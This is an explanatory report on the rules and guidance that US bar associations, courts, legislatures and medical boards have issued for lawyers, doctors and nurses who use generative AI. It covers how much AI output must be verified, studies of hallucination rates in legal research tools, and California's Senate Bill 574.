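# What Bar Associations and Medical Boards Require of Professionals Who Use AI

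## Who sets the rules for lawyers, doctors and nurses, and which of them bind?

Lawyers, doctors and nurses in the United States may use artificial intelligence in much of their work. Since late 2023, the bodies that license, advise and judge them have published dozens of documents on how to do so. Under almost all of these, the person who holds the licence is responsible for the work, whatever software helped produce it. A lawyer can depart from some of the documents without breaking any rule, but breaching others can lose a client's case or end a career. To interpret a statement such as "the bar requires lawyers to check AI output", a reader therefore needs to know which bar is meant and whether it has the power to require anything.

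### The technology

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. It composes answers from patterns in very large amounts of data and doesn't look them up unless someone has connected it to a database. A lawyer might use it to write a first draft of a brief, and a doctor might use it to summarize a patient's record.

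A hallucination is plausible output with no basis in fact. The standard legal example is a citation to a decision that no court issued, complete with party names, a date and a page number. In a medical note, it might be a symptom the patient never mentioned. The Alaska Bar Association's ethics committee warned in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025) that these outputs "appear on their face to be accurate". A reader cannot spot them by their style and has to check another source.

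An AI agent plans and carries out several steps, using other software, without a human prompting each one. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives as examples preparing discovery responses (the answers one side in a lawsuit must give to the other's demands for information) and handling client intake. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which returns its draft to the person who asked for it, an agent with access to the firm's email may send the draft before that person sees it.

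### The ladder for lawyers

Each state licenses its own lawyers, usually under the authority of its highest court. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national body that lawyers join voluntarily, does not license them. It influences state rules through its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that binds lawyers only where a state adopts it. Justia's fifty-state survey, *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, notes that many states have based their own rules on that template.

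Not every organization called a "bar" has power over lawyers. The State Bar of California is a public agency that licenses and disciplines lawyers, and the Florida Bar prosecutes misconduct on behalf of the state's supreme court. The New York State Bar Association, however, is a voluntary society, and the state's appellate courts admit and remove lawyers.

Ethics opinions, in which a bar committee advises how existing conduct rules apply to a situation, carry the least authority. The national reference point on AI is Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). It is only persuasive unless a state adopts it or a court bases a ruling on it, according to *AI legal regulation by state* (2026), a list of such documents by the legal-technology vendor Vaquill AI. State opinions are mostly advisory too. The Florida Bar's opens with "Advisory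 ethics opinions are not binding", and New Mexico's does not bind lawyers, the disciplinary board or any tribunal.

Nobody can punish a lawyer merely for departing from an ethics opinion, but the opinion interprets rules that do bind, and a disciplinary panel will probably start from its own state's interpretation. For that reason, Vaquill AI, a vendor, tells firms to treat their home state's guidance as mandatory, which is sound advice.

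Bar guidance in toolkits, staff guides and task force reports is even less formal. The State Bar of Georgia states that its toolkit is not a formal opinion, and the board staff who wrote Ohio's guide note that it does not reflect the board's views. Length and formal approval do not make guidance binding. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) run to 96 pages, and its House of Delegates approved them on 31 October 2026, but the association is voluntary and cannot suspend anyone's licence.

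A state's highest court typically adopts the conduct rules for lawyers, a disciplinary office investigates complaints, and the court or its disciplinary board can reprimand, suspend or disbar lawyers who break the rules. On 8 January 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court became the first in the country to amend its conduct rules specifically for AI, according to *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (*Colorado Lawyer*, 2026). Two judges and a former prosecutor who took part in the process wrote the article, which calls the result "modest and neutral". The court added a paragraph on the scope of the rules and changed the comments to the rule on competence, but comments only explain a rule and do not add duties to it. A Colorado lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing today faces discipline under the same duties of competence and candour as before.

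A single court order can contain texts with different levels of authority, which readers can easily confuse. In June 2026 the Rhode Island Supreme Court (2026) amended a comment to its competence rule and adopted guidelines on generative AI in the same order. Under the amended comment, which does not mention AI, lawyers are to keep up with "existing and developing technology". The guidelines discuss AI at length, but the court stated that they do not "carry the force of law".

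Court rules govern the papers people file, and the judge in each case enforces them. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule* describes a change that Florida's highest court made to its signature rule, effective 15 June 2026. Anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, now vouches that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. A Florida judge can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, the New York State Unified Court System* (2026) announces a similar duty to check for fabricated material, drawn from existing rules against false statements and frivolous arguments.

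Many court policies on AI do not apply to lawyers. California's Rule of Court 10.430 and Delaware's interim policy, for example, cover only judges and court staff. But a federal district can require more than the state around it, as the Northern District of Texas does with its own disclosure rule.

Statutes rank highest among these rules. A legislature can bind lawyers directly and choose the penalty, as California's has done with a law on generative AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

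### The ladder for doctors and nurses

The American Medical Association and the American Nurses Association publish codes of ethics and policy statements but, like the ABA, do not license anyone. Such an association can at most censure or expel a member, and an expelled doctor can go on seeing patients.

The licensing boards themselves belong to federations. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is a national non-profit. FSMB (2024) announced that delegates from the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards had adopted a report on AI in clinical care that spring. The report's recommendations are not binding, and each board decides which to adopt. Writing on JD Supra in 2024, Amy Joseph and Jeremy Sherer of the law firm Orrick noted that people from nine medical boards sat on the committee behind the report, so doctors can read it as a sign of how boards are likely to think.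 The National Council of State Boards of Nursing is the equivalent federation for nursing, and it too can only advise boards on how to regulate practice.

State medical and nursing boards control clinicians' licences. They can reprimand a clinician, attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it, and where the legislature allows, they can write regulations that bind like law. They don't need a special rule on AI to discipline a doctor who signs a false record written by software, because they disciplined people for signing false records long before software wrote notes. The boards are subject to the statute that creates them, usually called a practice act, which also defines what counts as practising medicine or nursing and makes it an offence to do so without a licence. In a 2024 survey of the field, Joseph and Sherer found little law aimed specifically at clinicians' use of AI.

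Clinicians have no equivalent of the court rule. Their notes are mostly just filed, whereas a lawyer's brief goes to a judge and to an opponent who has every reason to look for mistakes in it.

### Discipline, sanctions and malpractice suits

People often run these together, and one careless act can lead to all of them, but they have different purposes and different judges.

Disciplinary proceedings concern the professional's licence. A client, patient, judge or colleague complains to the disciplinary office or the board, which considers whether the professional broke a rule and is still fit to practise. It can act even if nobody was harmed. The outcome protects the public but seldom compensates the complainant.

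A court sanction is a penalty that a judge imposes for conduct in the case at hand, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, or the striking of a document. It does not affect the lawyer's licence, although the judge may also refer the lawyer for discipline. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made fabricated citations widely known, a federal judge in New York sanctioned the lawyers, but they could still practise. Later that year, Colorado's disciplinary judge temporarily suspended a lawyer from practice for a similar error in *People v. Crabill*.

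A malpractice suit is a private claim for money. The client or patient has to prove that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused a loss. Under the Model Rules, breaking a conduct rule does not by itself make a lawyer liable, but a court may treat it as evidence of careless work. Advisory documents, such as an ethics opinion or a federation's policy, bind nobody, but an injured party can try to use them in the same way, to show what a careful professional would have done.

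### The documents so far

The table lists the main documents for lawyers and doctors. Most of the dates and legal descriptions come from Vaquill AI's list, last checked on 12 October 2026. The latest entry is still a proposal. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a draft opinion that would keep AI agents away from depositions and negotiations.

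| Date | Document | Issuer | Profession | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Nov 2023 | Practical Guidance, first version | State Bar of California | Lawyers | Guidance only |
| 19 Jan 2024 | Ethics Opinion 24-1 | Florida Bar | Lawyers | Advisory |
| 26 Feb 2024 | *Future of Health* report on AI | American Medical Association | Doctors | None |
| Apr 2024 | Report on AI in clinical practice | FSMB | Doctors | Recommendations to boards |
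| 29 Jul 2024 | Formal Opinion 512 | American Bar Association | Lawyers | Persuasive |
| Feb 2025 | Opinion 705 | Texas Professional Ethics Committee | Lawyers | Advisory |
| Apr 2025 | Ethics Opinion 2025-1 | Alaska Bar Association | Lawyers | Advisory |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, on fees | Virginia State Bar | Lawyers | Unclear: the state's supreme court approved it |
| 8 Jan 2026 | Amendments to the conduct rules | Colorado Supreme Court | Lawyers | Part of the binding rules, as scope and comments |
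| 14 May 2026 | Practical Guidance, second version | State Bar of California | Lawyers | Guidance only |
| 1 Jun 2026 | Part 161 | New York Unified Court System | Lawyers | Binds lawyers who file in state courts |
| 15 Jun 2026 | Rule 2.515, as amended | Florida Supreme Court | Lawyers | Binds everyone who signs a filing |
| Jun 2026 | Comment on competence, with AI guidelines | Rhode Island Supreme Court | Lawyers | Comment is part of the rules; guidelines are advisory |
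| 23 Jun 2026 | Practice Book section 4-9 | Connecticut courts | Lawyers | Binds everyone who files in the Superior Court |
| 30 Sep 2026 | Senate Bill 574 | California legislature | Lawyers | Statute, in force from 1 Jan 2027 |
| 31 Oct 2026 | Legal Ethics Guidelines | New York State Bar Association | Lawyers | Advisory |
| Dec 2026 | Proposed opinion on AI agents | Florida Bar | Lawyers | None yet; advisory if adopted |

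At least 27 states and the District of Columbia have guidance for lawyers on using AI, if guidance includes a letter from the Louisiana Supreme Court's lawyer and a magazine column by Minnesota's director of lawyer discipline. Vaquill AI lists 23 jurisdictions where a bar or the highest court has issued guidance. NetForLawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), last updated in July, adds Illinois, Michigan, Mississippi and New Jersey, and the State Bar of Arizona's *Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* brings the total to 28. There may be more, since neither list claims to be complete. Sixteen of the 28 have a numbered ethics opinion addressed to lawyers, counting an informal opinion in Missouri and opinions from the New York City Bar.

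Most of these documents apply existing duties to AI. Alabama's 2026 opinion creates no new obligations, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The Rhode Island Judiciary's *Interim Guidelines Ethical Use of Generative AI by RI Lawyers* compares generative AI to the arrival of computers and the internet, which did not change lawyers' responsibilities. NWSidebar's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) describes the Oregon opinion as "not plowing any new ground". Alaska's committee listed fourteen earlier documents from other bodies and said they had reached similar conclusions. The court rules and California's statute come closest to adding a duty, and the bodies that wrote them also have the power to punish.

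There is a decent argument for leaving the rules unchanged. Colorado's drafters assumed that the rules apply whatever technology a lawyer uses, and they wanted to avoid amending them again for each new product. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might well not have covered AI agents.

California's regulators agree that the current rules already cover AI, but they have proposed changing the comments on six of them. The State Bar's ethics committee drafted the changes after a request from the state's supreme court in August 2025. It explained in a notice that a committee of the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) circulated in July that AI was spreading and lawyers were still filing invented authorities. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put a revised set out for comment in June, and the changes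 were still proposals in October. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported that a New York City Bar committee wants to go further and write a national framework into the Model Rules. Even if the ABA agreed, the new text would bind lawyers only in states that adopted it.

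## How much of an AI's output must a lawyer check?

The American Bar Association says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Its ethics committee took this position in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, about a year after the sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*. The legal-technology site LawSites called the opinion the association's first major pronouncement on generative AI in law practice, though it mostly applies familiar duties. Several of these concern confidentiality, communication with clients, supervision and fees, but the amount of checking depends on the duty of competence, which lawyers owe to their clients, and the duty of candour, which they owe to the courts.

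### The duty of competence

Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to bring to each matter the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation it reasonably needs. Since 2012, a comment to the rule has also said they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

For generative AI, the committee took this to mean that a lawyer needs a "reasonable understanding" of what the tool can and cannot do. Lawyers need not become experts, and those who lack this understanding may rely on someone who has it. They must keep it current as the tools change. Conley (2025), in *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI*, read the opinion alongside the state bars' guidance and summarized the requirement as making an informed decision that using this tool for this task is in the client's interest.

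A lawyer seems to lack the information needed to decide how much AI output to check. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed New York's court rules, bar reports and training materials and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. Existing studies show how often certain tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how easily a reader would have noticed them. An outside specialist has no better data than the lawyer.

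A lawyer may not rely solely on an AI tool to advise a client or negotiate a claim, because both call for professional judgment. Conley describes this as retaining "cognitive agency" and warns that people gradually lose the ability to do, or even understand, the tasks they leave to a machine.

For other work, the committee's minimum is that lawyers should never rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". Muchman (2024), a law professor who sits on the committee, wrote that uncritical reliance is "almost certainly malpractice". Above that minimum, the right amount of checking varies with the task. For example, Muchman wrote that reviewing documents with AI takes more checking than using it to generate ideas.

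The committee then described two situations in which a lawyer may check less, and these have drawn most of the criticism.

In the first, a lawyer uses a tool to summarize many long contracts. The lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller subset of the contracts and finding its summaries accurate, so would not necessarily have to read them all.

Tools designed for legal practice, or for a discrete legal task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or ...", particularly if the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

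### What a clean sample of contracts proves

The committee did not say how large the subset should be, and the size matters a great deal. Suppose a lawyer has AI summaries of 1,000 contracts, checks 20 at random against the contracts, and finds all 20 correct. A fairly bad tool would often pass the same test.

If a share *p* of the summaries is wrong, the chance that 20 in a row are right is (1 − *p*)^20. A tool that gets one contract in twenty wrong would therefore pass a check of 20 summaries about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

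After 20 clean checks, up to about 139 of the 1,000 summaries could still be wrong, though the true error rate may be far lower. This figure comes from the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate that the test fails to rule out. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of 20 clean checks is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), which is about 13.9%.

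| Clean checks, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong summaries per 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |

Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of the upper bound on the error rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean checks if the set of contracts is very large. With 1,000 contracts, about 260 would be enough, because the ones the lawyer has read are no longer in doubt. A single error among the first 20 would raise the upper bound to about 22%.

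All of this depends on three assumptions, and an ordinary law office could easily break any of them.

The sample has to be random. A lawyer who checks twenty short supply agreements from the top of the folder learns very little about how well the AI handled the ninety-page leases further down.

The tool also has to stay the same between the test and the real work. LexisNexis, which sells one of the two dominant legal databases in the United States, withdrew from a comparison of legal AI tools in early 2025. It told the trade site Artificial Lawyer that an upgrade to its product had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). An upgrade could also make a lawyer's own test of 20 contracts out of date.

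Finally, the 13.9% bound covers only errors that the lawyer would notice. If the lawyer misses half of all errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 28%.

National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes the committee for leaving out such conditions. The contract example does not mention whether the sample is representative, how much is at stake or how a missed provision would harm the client. According to the article, testing a subset is acceptable if the summaries are used for triage or a first pass, but anyone relying on them beyond that should have tested recently on the same matter, with the same tool, workflow and documents.

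Williams questions whether sampling suits generative AI at all. Courts have accepted sampling for more than a decade in e-discovery, where software sorts a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant. A human can determine the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, such as the share of relevant documents found. Williams argues that generated text has none of these advantages, because checking it can take as long as writing it, each document is unique, and one bad error may matter more than the overall error rate.

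This seems too strong for contract summaries. The set of contracts is fixed, and a lawyer can tell whether a summary is right by reading the contract, so the arithmetic of sampling works much as it does in e-discovery. But Williams's last point still applies. When one company buys another, an overlooked clause that lets the biggest customer end its contract could matter more than the other 999 contracts. It is safer to read the most important contracts and sample the rest.

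### "Trust but verify"

The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) adopts the American Bar Association's passage on checking in full, including both examples. The state's ethics committee considered whether lawyers must verify "all work performed by generative AI" and answered that they must verify the work, omitting the word "all". It said lawyers should treat the tool as a "virtual assistant", remain fully responsible for what it produces, and "trust but verify".

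The National Law Review article objects to the word "trust" in that slogan. It argues that a lawyer should treat AI output as unverified until someone has confirmed it, because the technology's main professional risk is that it produces plausible falsehoods. It also rejects the idea that lawyers can check less once they have experience with a tool. The American Bar Association's own committee called these tools "a rapidly moving target", so a product that worked well for a lawyer last month may have changed since.

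The sampling arithmetic strengthens this objection. A lawyer who has used a research tool 20 times without noticing an invented case has, at best, the same evidence as the lawyer with 20 clean contracts, and probably worse, because few people check every answer from a tool they have started to trust.

Some vendors also use the slogan "trust but verify". LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares old and new versions of their web pages. In spring 2024 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but it now calls them "trustworthy" on the same page. vLex dropped a heading about safeguarding against hallucination and adopted "trust but verify". One lawyer told a court that he had relied on the LexisNexis promise, and the court fined him $3,500.

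Mississippi's committee objected that if lawyers must repeat all the tool's work by other methods, "there is no point in using those tools in the first place". That is plainly true of summarizing a thousand contracts, since a full check means reading all of them. The objection is much less persuasive for legal research. Finding the right case can take hours, but looking up a case the tool has found takes minutes, so a lawyer can check every citation and still save time.

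The critic and the Mississippi committee disagree less than the article's title suggests. The critic also wants lawyers to verify "according to risk", and the committee never excused anyone from verifying. They still disagree about whether a tool's legal label or good track record should reduce how much lawyers check its legal research, and the critic is right on this point. California's regulators have also chosen stricter wording than the American Bar Association's.

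Even a strict instruction to verify AI output leaves open how much a lawyer must check. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026. The law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material. Williams criticizes the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task needed.

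### How often legal research tools are wrong

In its second example, the committee assumes that tools designed for lawyers are more reliable, but the opinion itself cites evidence against this from a Stanford study. The study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), found that the leading companies' legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately.

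Those figures are now out of date. LLRX, which praises the study, says that people who cite it against vendors in 2026 are "foolish and cringe" because the products have improved so much. Newer tests show better results on some tasks, but none supports one overall error rate for legal AI.

The most favourable evidence on AI's accuracy comes from the *VLAIR* study of legal research, which the benchmarking company Vals AI published in October 2025. Large law firms supplied 200 questions of the kind that come up in private practice, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, scored 80%. All four beat a group of practising lawyers who worked without generative AI.

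The legal products did cite better sources, by six points on average. This makes their answers easier to check, but not more likely to be right.

The study has limitations. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI disclosed that at least one of the companies it tested was a customer. The study used a single prompt for each question, with no follow-up, which is not how most lawyers do research.

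Westlaw and LexisNexis, two of the missing leaders, did badly on a harder task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools they sell for comparing the law of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored about 50%.

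Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed but also reported 596 that did not. When asked whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, for example, it answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the code. Lexis+ AI reported few nonexistent laws but found only 29% of the real ones. A lawyer can catch Westlaw's kind of mistake by reading the cited sections, but that check won't reveal the states that Lexis+ AI missed, because they do not appear in its answer.

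These scores may understate the commercial tools' accuracy. The answer key was a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled by hand over several months, and it had omissions. Afane and colleagues corrected for these omissions only when scoring STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build, which raised its measured accuracy from 83% to 92%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from their questions.

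Most legal research products search a collection of legal texts and pass what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight such systems, built from standard research components, on European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best system, which used GPT-5, 8% of the answers on the civil code and 20% of those on data protection contained at least one claim that the sources did not support. In the worst system, nearly half of the answers contained such a claim.

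A system's error rate depends on whether a study counts claims or answers. On data protection, the best system's answers averaged about 18 separate claims. Only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported, but a fifth of the answers contained unsupported claims, usually one or two each. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1.5% error rate even though a lawyer using the product would find something wrong in a fifth of its answers. The systems also did poorly on questions that rested on a false assumption, which is a concern for any lawyer who starts research with a mistaken idea of the law.

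Newer AI models do not always hallucinate fewer citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% in the early models to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so each document took longer to check.

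GPT-5.1 is the newest model named in any of these studies, so current products may well do better. But the legal products Vals AI tested were no more accurate than ChatGPT, and two of the best-known legal brands did only a little better than chance on fifty-state surveys. A tool's legal branding is therefore a poor reason to check its answers less. The type of task is a better guide, and the evidence supports the committee's general principle more than its example.

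### Papers that go to a court

The committee was much less flexible about court filings. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must review the AI's output, "including analysis and citations to authority", and correct any errors. The errors it listed include misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments and "a failure to include controlling legal authority", meaning a decision or statute that the court must follow. The passage does not allow lawyers to check only a sample, or to check less because a tool is built for lawyers or has worked well before.

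Under the committee's reading of Model Rule 3.3, the rule on candour, lawyers must review AI output before filing it with a court. The rule forbids *knowingly* making false statements to a court, but the duty to review leaves little room for lawyers to use their failure to check as an excuse.

Stricter checking makes practical sense because small error rates add up over a brief. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each citation has a 1.23% chance of being invented, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for the best model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented case is 1 − 0.9877^20, or about 22%. At the 6.57% rate for GPT-5.1, it is about 74%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures. Even so, a lawyer who spot-checks five of the 20 citations will often file a fake one, and a single fake can bring a sanction.

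Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires a "reasonable inquiry" into the legal basis of a filing. Conley considers the rule imprecise because it works against a lawyer who cites invented cases but is unlikely to reach one who misses a better argument through careless use of AI. It also generally gives the accused lawyer a chance to correct the filing first. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 because its rules already required careful checking.

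To catch errors in an AI's citations, a lawyer has to read the cited cases as well as confirm that they exist. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim with a real citation can still be unreliable, because the source does not support it for the jurisdiction, date or stage of the case at issue. In real filings, Liu and colleagues found page references that led to the wrong passage, quotations that the judge never wrote, and genuine decisions cited for things they did not decide.

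Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The best system, a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases, caught 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of the wrong page references. Judging by its overall score, about six in ten of the citations it flagged were correct. A lawyer could use such a checker as an extra pass, but would still have to read the cases it didn't flag.

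None of these checks finds an authority that the AI left out. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a false quotation, which a lawyer can compare with the source, from errors of omission, which leave no trace in the text. One New York judge has called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings. The committee's list requires lawyers to correct such omissions, which they can do only by researching the question themselves, so for the controlling law, at least, they have to repeat the tool's work.

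## What does California's law add for lawyers?

From 1 January 2027, California lawyers who use generative AI must disclose that use to the court for every document they submit, and a responsible lawyer must personally verify every citation in a filing. Both duties come from Senate Bill 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight counts California among the first states to explicitly regulate lawyers' use of generative AI (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*).

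Much of the rest of the law puts existing professional duties into statute. The State Bar of California has been trying to add similar duties to the comments on its conduct rules, but it is still consulting on the wording.

### From guidance to draft comments

The State Bar published its first guidance on generative AI in November 2023, as nonbinding advice. In a letter dated 22 August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving the guidance's principles into the comments on the conduct rules, and asked it to consider adding guidance on AI agents. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the letter and explains to the State Bar's trustees how its ethics committee responded. The committee rewrote the guidance and drafted changes to the comments on six rules. The new guidance replaced the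 2023 version in May 2026.

The new guidance divides competence into two duties. Before using an AI system, a lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations and risks. The lawyer must then review, verify and correct its output with the learning and skill reasonably needed for the case. Besides catching invented cases, the lawyer must keep control of strategy. Lawyers must also reassess a system periodically, including when they give it a new kind of task.

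The American Bar Association's opinion allows less checking when a lawyer has good experience with a tool, while California's guidance has no such allowance. However, California's guidance has dropped a useful suggestion from 2023 that lawyers supplement AI research with their own. This seems a mistake, since checking an AI's citations does not reveal what the AI left out.

### What changed between the drafts

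The ethics committee approved its first draft comments on 13 March 2026. The strictest comment, on competence, required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they used in representing a client. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) pointed out that the comment had no exception for routine or low-stakes work.

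Public comment closed on 4 May. On 12 June the committee approved a revised set for a second round of comment, which ran until 6 August.

| Rule | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Review and verify any output used for a client | Exercise judgment over "all aspects" of AI use; verify legal authorities cited to clients or other parties |
| 1.4, communication | Inform the client if AI use poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Keep evaluating whether the client needs to know |
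| 1.6, confidentiality | Exposing information to an AI tool counts as revealing it if the risk of misuse is "material" | The risk must be "substantial" |
| 3.3, candour | Verify that authorities cited to a court exist and are accurate | No change |
| 5.1, managers | Make reasonable efforts to set firm policies on AI | No change |
| 5.3, nonlawyer staff | Instruct and supervise staff in their use of technology, including AI | No change |

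The June draft of the comment covers more of what a lawyer does with AI than the March draft did, including what the lawyer types in, but it narrows the duty to verify. That duty now applies only to legal authorities, whereas in March it applied to every output the lawyer used. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) is therefore only half right in reporting that the revision broadened the competence requirements. Under the June draft, a lawyer could use professional judgment to decide that some outputs need only a light check, which brings the draft closer to the American Bar Association's position.

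The committee proposes to change only the comments, which explain the rules, and even these changes would need the California Supreme Court's approval. LawNext therefore seems to have gone too far in expecting the amendments to make AI-specific obligations part of the enforceable rules.

The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another round of AI amendments, open for comment until 12 January 2027, so the March and June wording is not final. The statute will take effect before the comment period closes.

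### Where Senate Bill 574 came from

Senator Thomas Umberg's bill combined an existing standard for judges with a court decision, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). Standard 10.80 advises California judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the state's Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs full of quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified".

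Because of these origins, the statute sets two standards for verification. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output in general, but must personally verify citations in court papers.

The Senate passed a milder version of the bill 39–0. The Assembly's version of 2 July added a ban on delegating legal practice to AI and a duty to disclose AI use to courts. Legislators also removed duties to avoid unlawful discrimination when using AI and to remove biased or offensive content from its output. An earlier version would have required judges to disclose their own reliance on AI, but the final law only directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit Standard 10.80.

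### The new duties in section 6068.1

GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law. The law's main addition is section 6068.1 of the Business and Professions Code, which begins by preserving the duties of competence and diligence. A lawyer who follows the new section can therefore still face discipline for careless work.

Under the next clause, a lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". The section defines neither delegation nor the practice of law. It clearly allows some help from AI, because the clauses that follow apply to lawyers who use AI "to assist in the practice of law". *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the ban as covering lawyers who "fully" hand over core work, such as drafting briefs. The word "fully" is not in the statute, but the ban probably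 makes sense only with some such limit.

Jonathan Morris, a partner at the law firm Gordon Rees, suggested a clearer boundary between AI use and delegation in a personal submission to the State Bar, *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (2026). Under his wording, using AI would not count as delegation if the lawyer kept independent judgment over important legal decisions and approved the AI's significant work before using it.

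The third clause bars lawyers from entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into an AI system unless access is limited to themselves and people they have authorized, who must be under a duty to keep the information confidential. Personal identifying information includes dates of birth, medical and financial details, and the addresses and phone numbers of witnesses. The State Bar's guidance lets a client consent to the risks of a less secure tool, but this clause has no exception for consent.

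The verification clause requires lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to check the accuracy of AI outputs, including all case and statutory citations. Lawyers must also take reasonable steps to correct errors in any material they use. The section does not define "reasonable", so what counts will presumably depend on the task and the stakes, much as it does under the American Bar Association's opinion.

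The last clause requires lawyers who use generative AI to disclose that use to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". It sets no minimum amount of use and does not specify any wording for the disclosure. The California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) describes the duty as applying when lawyers use AI to produce a document. The clause's text is broader and may also cover a lawyer who used AI for research and then wrote the brief without it. For material they provide to the public, lawyers need only consider disclosure.

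Section 6068.1 sets no penalty of its own. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), which covers an early version of the section, says courts would enforce it through sanctions and the State Bar through discipline.

### The citation rule for court filings

The bill also amends section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who presents a paper to a court vouches for its contents. The paper may no longer contain any citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified", including citations found without AI. A filing with an unverified citation breaks the rule even if the citation is correct.

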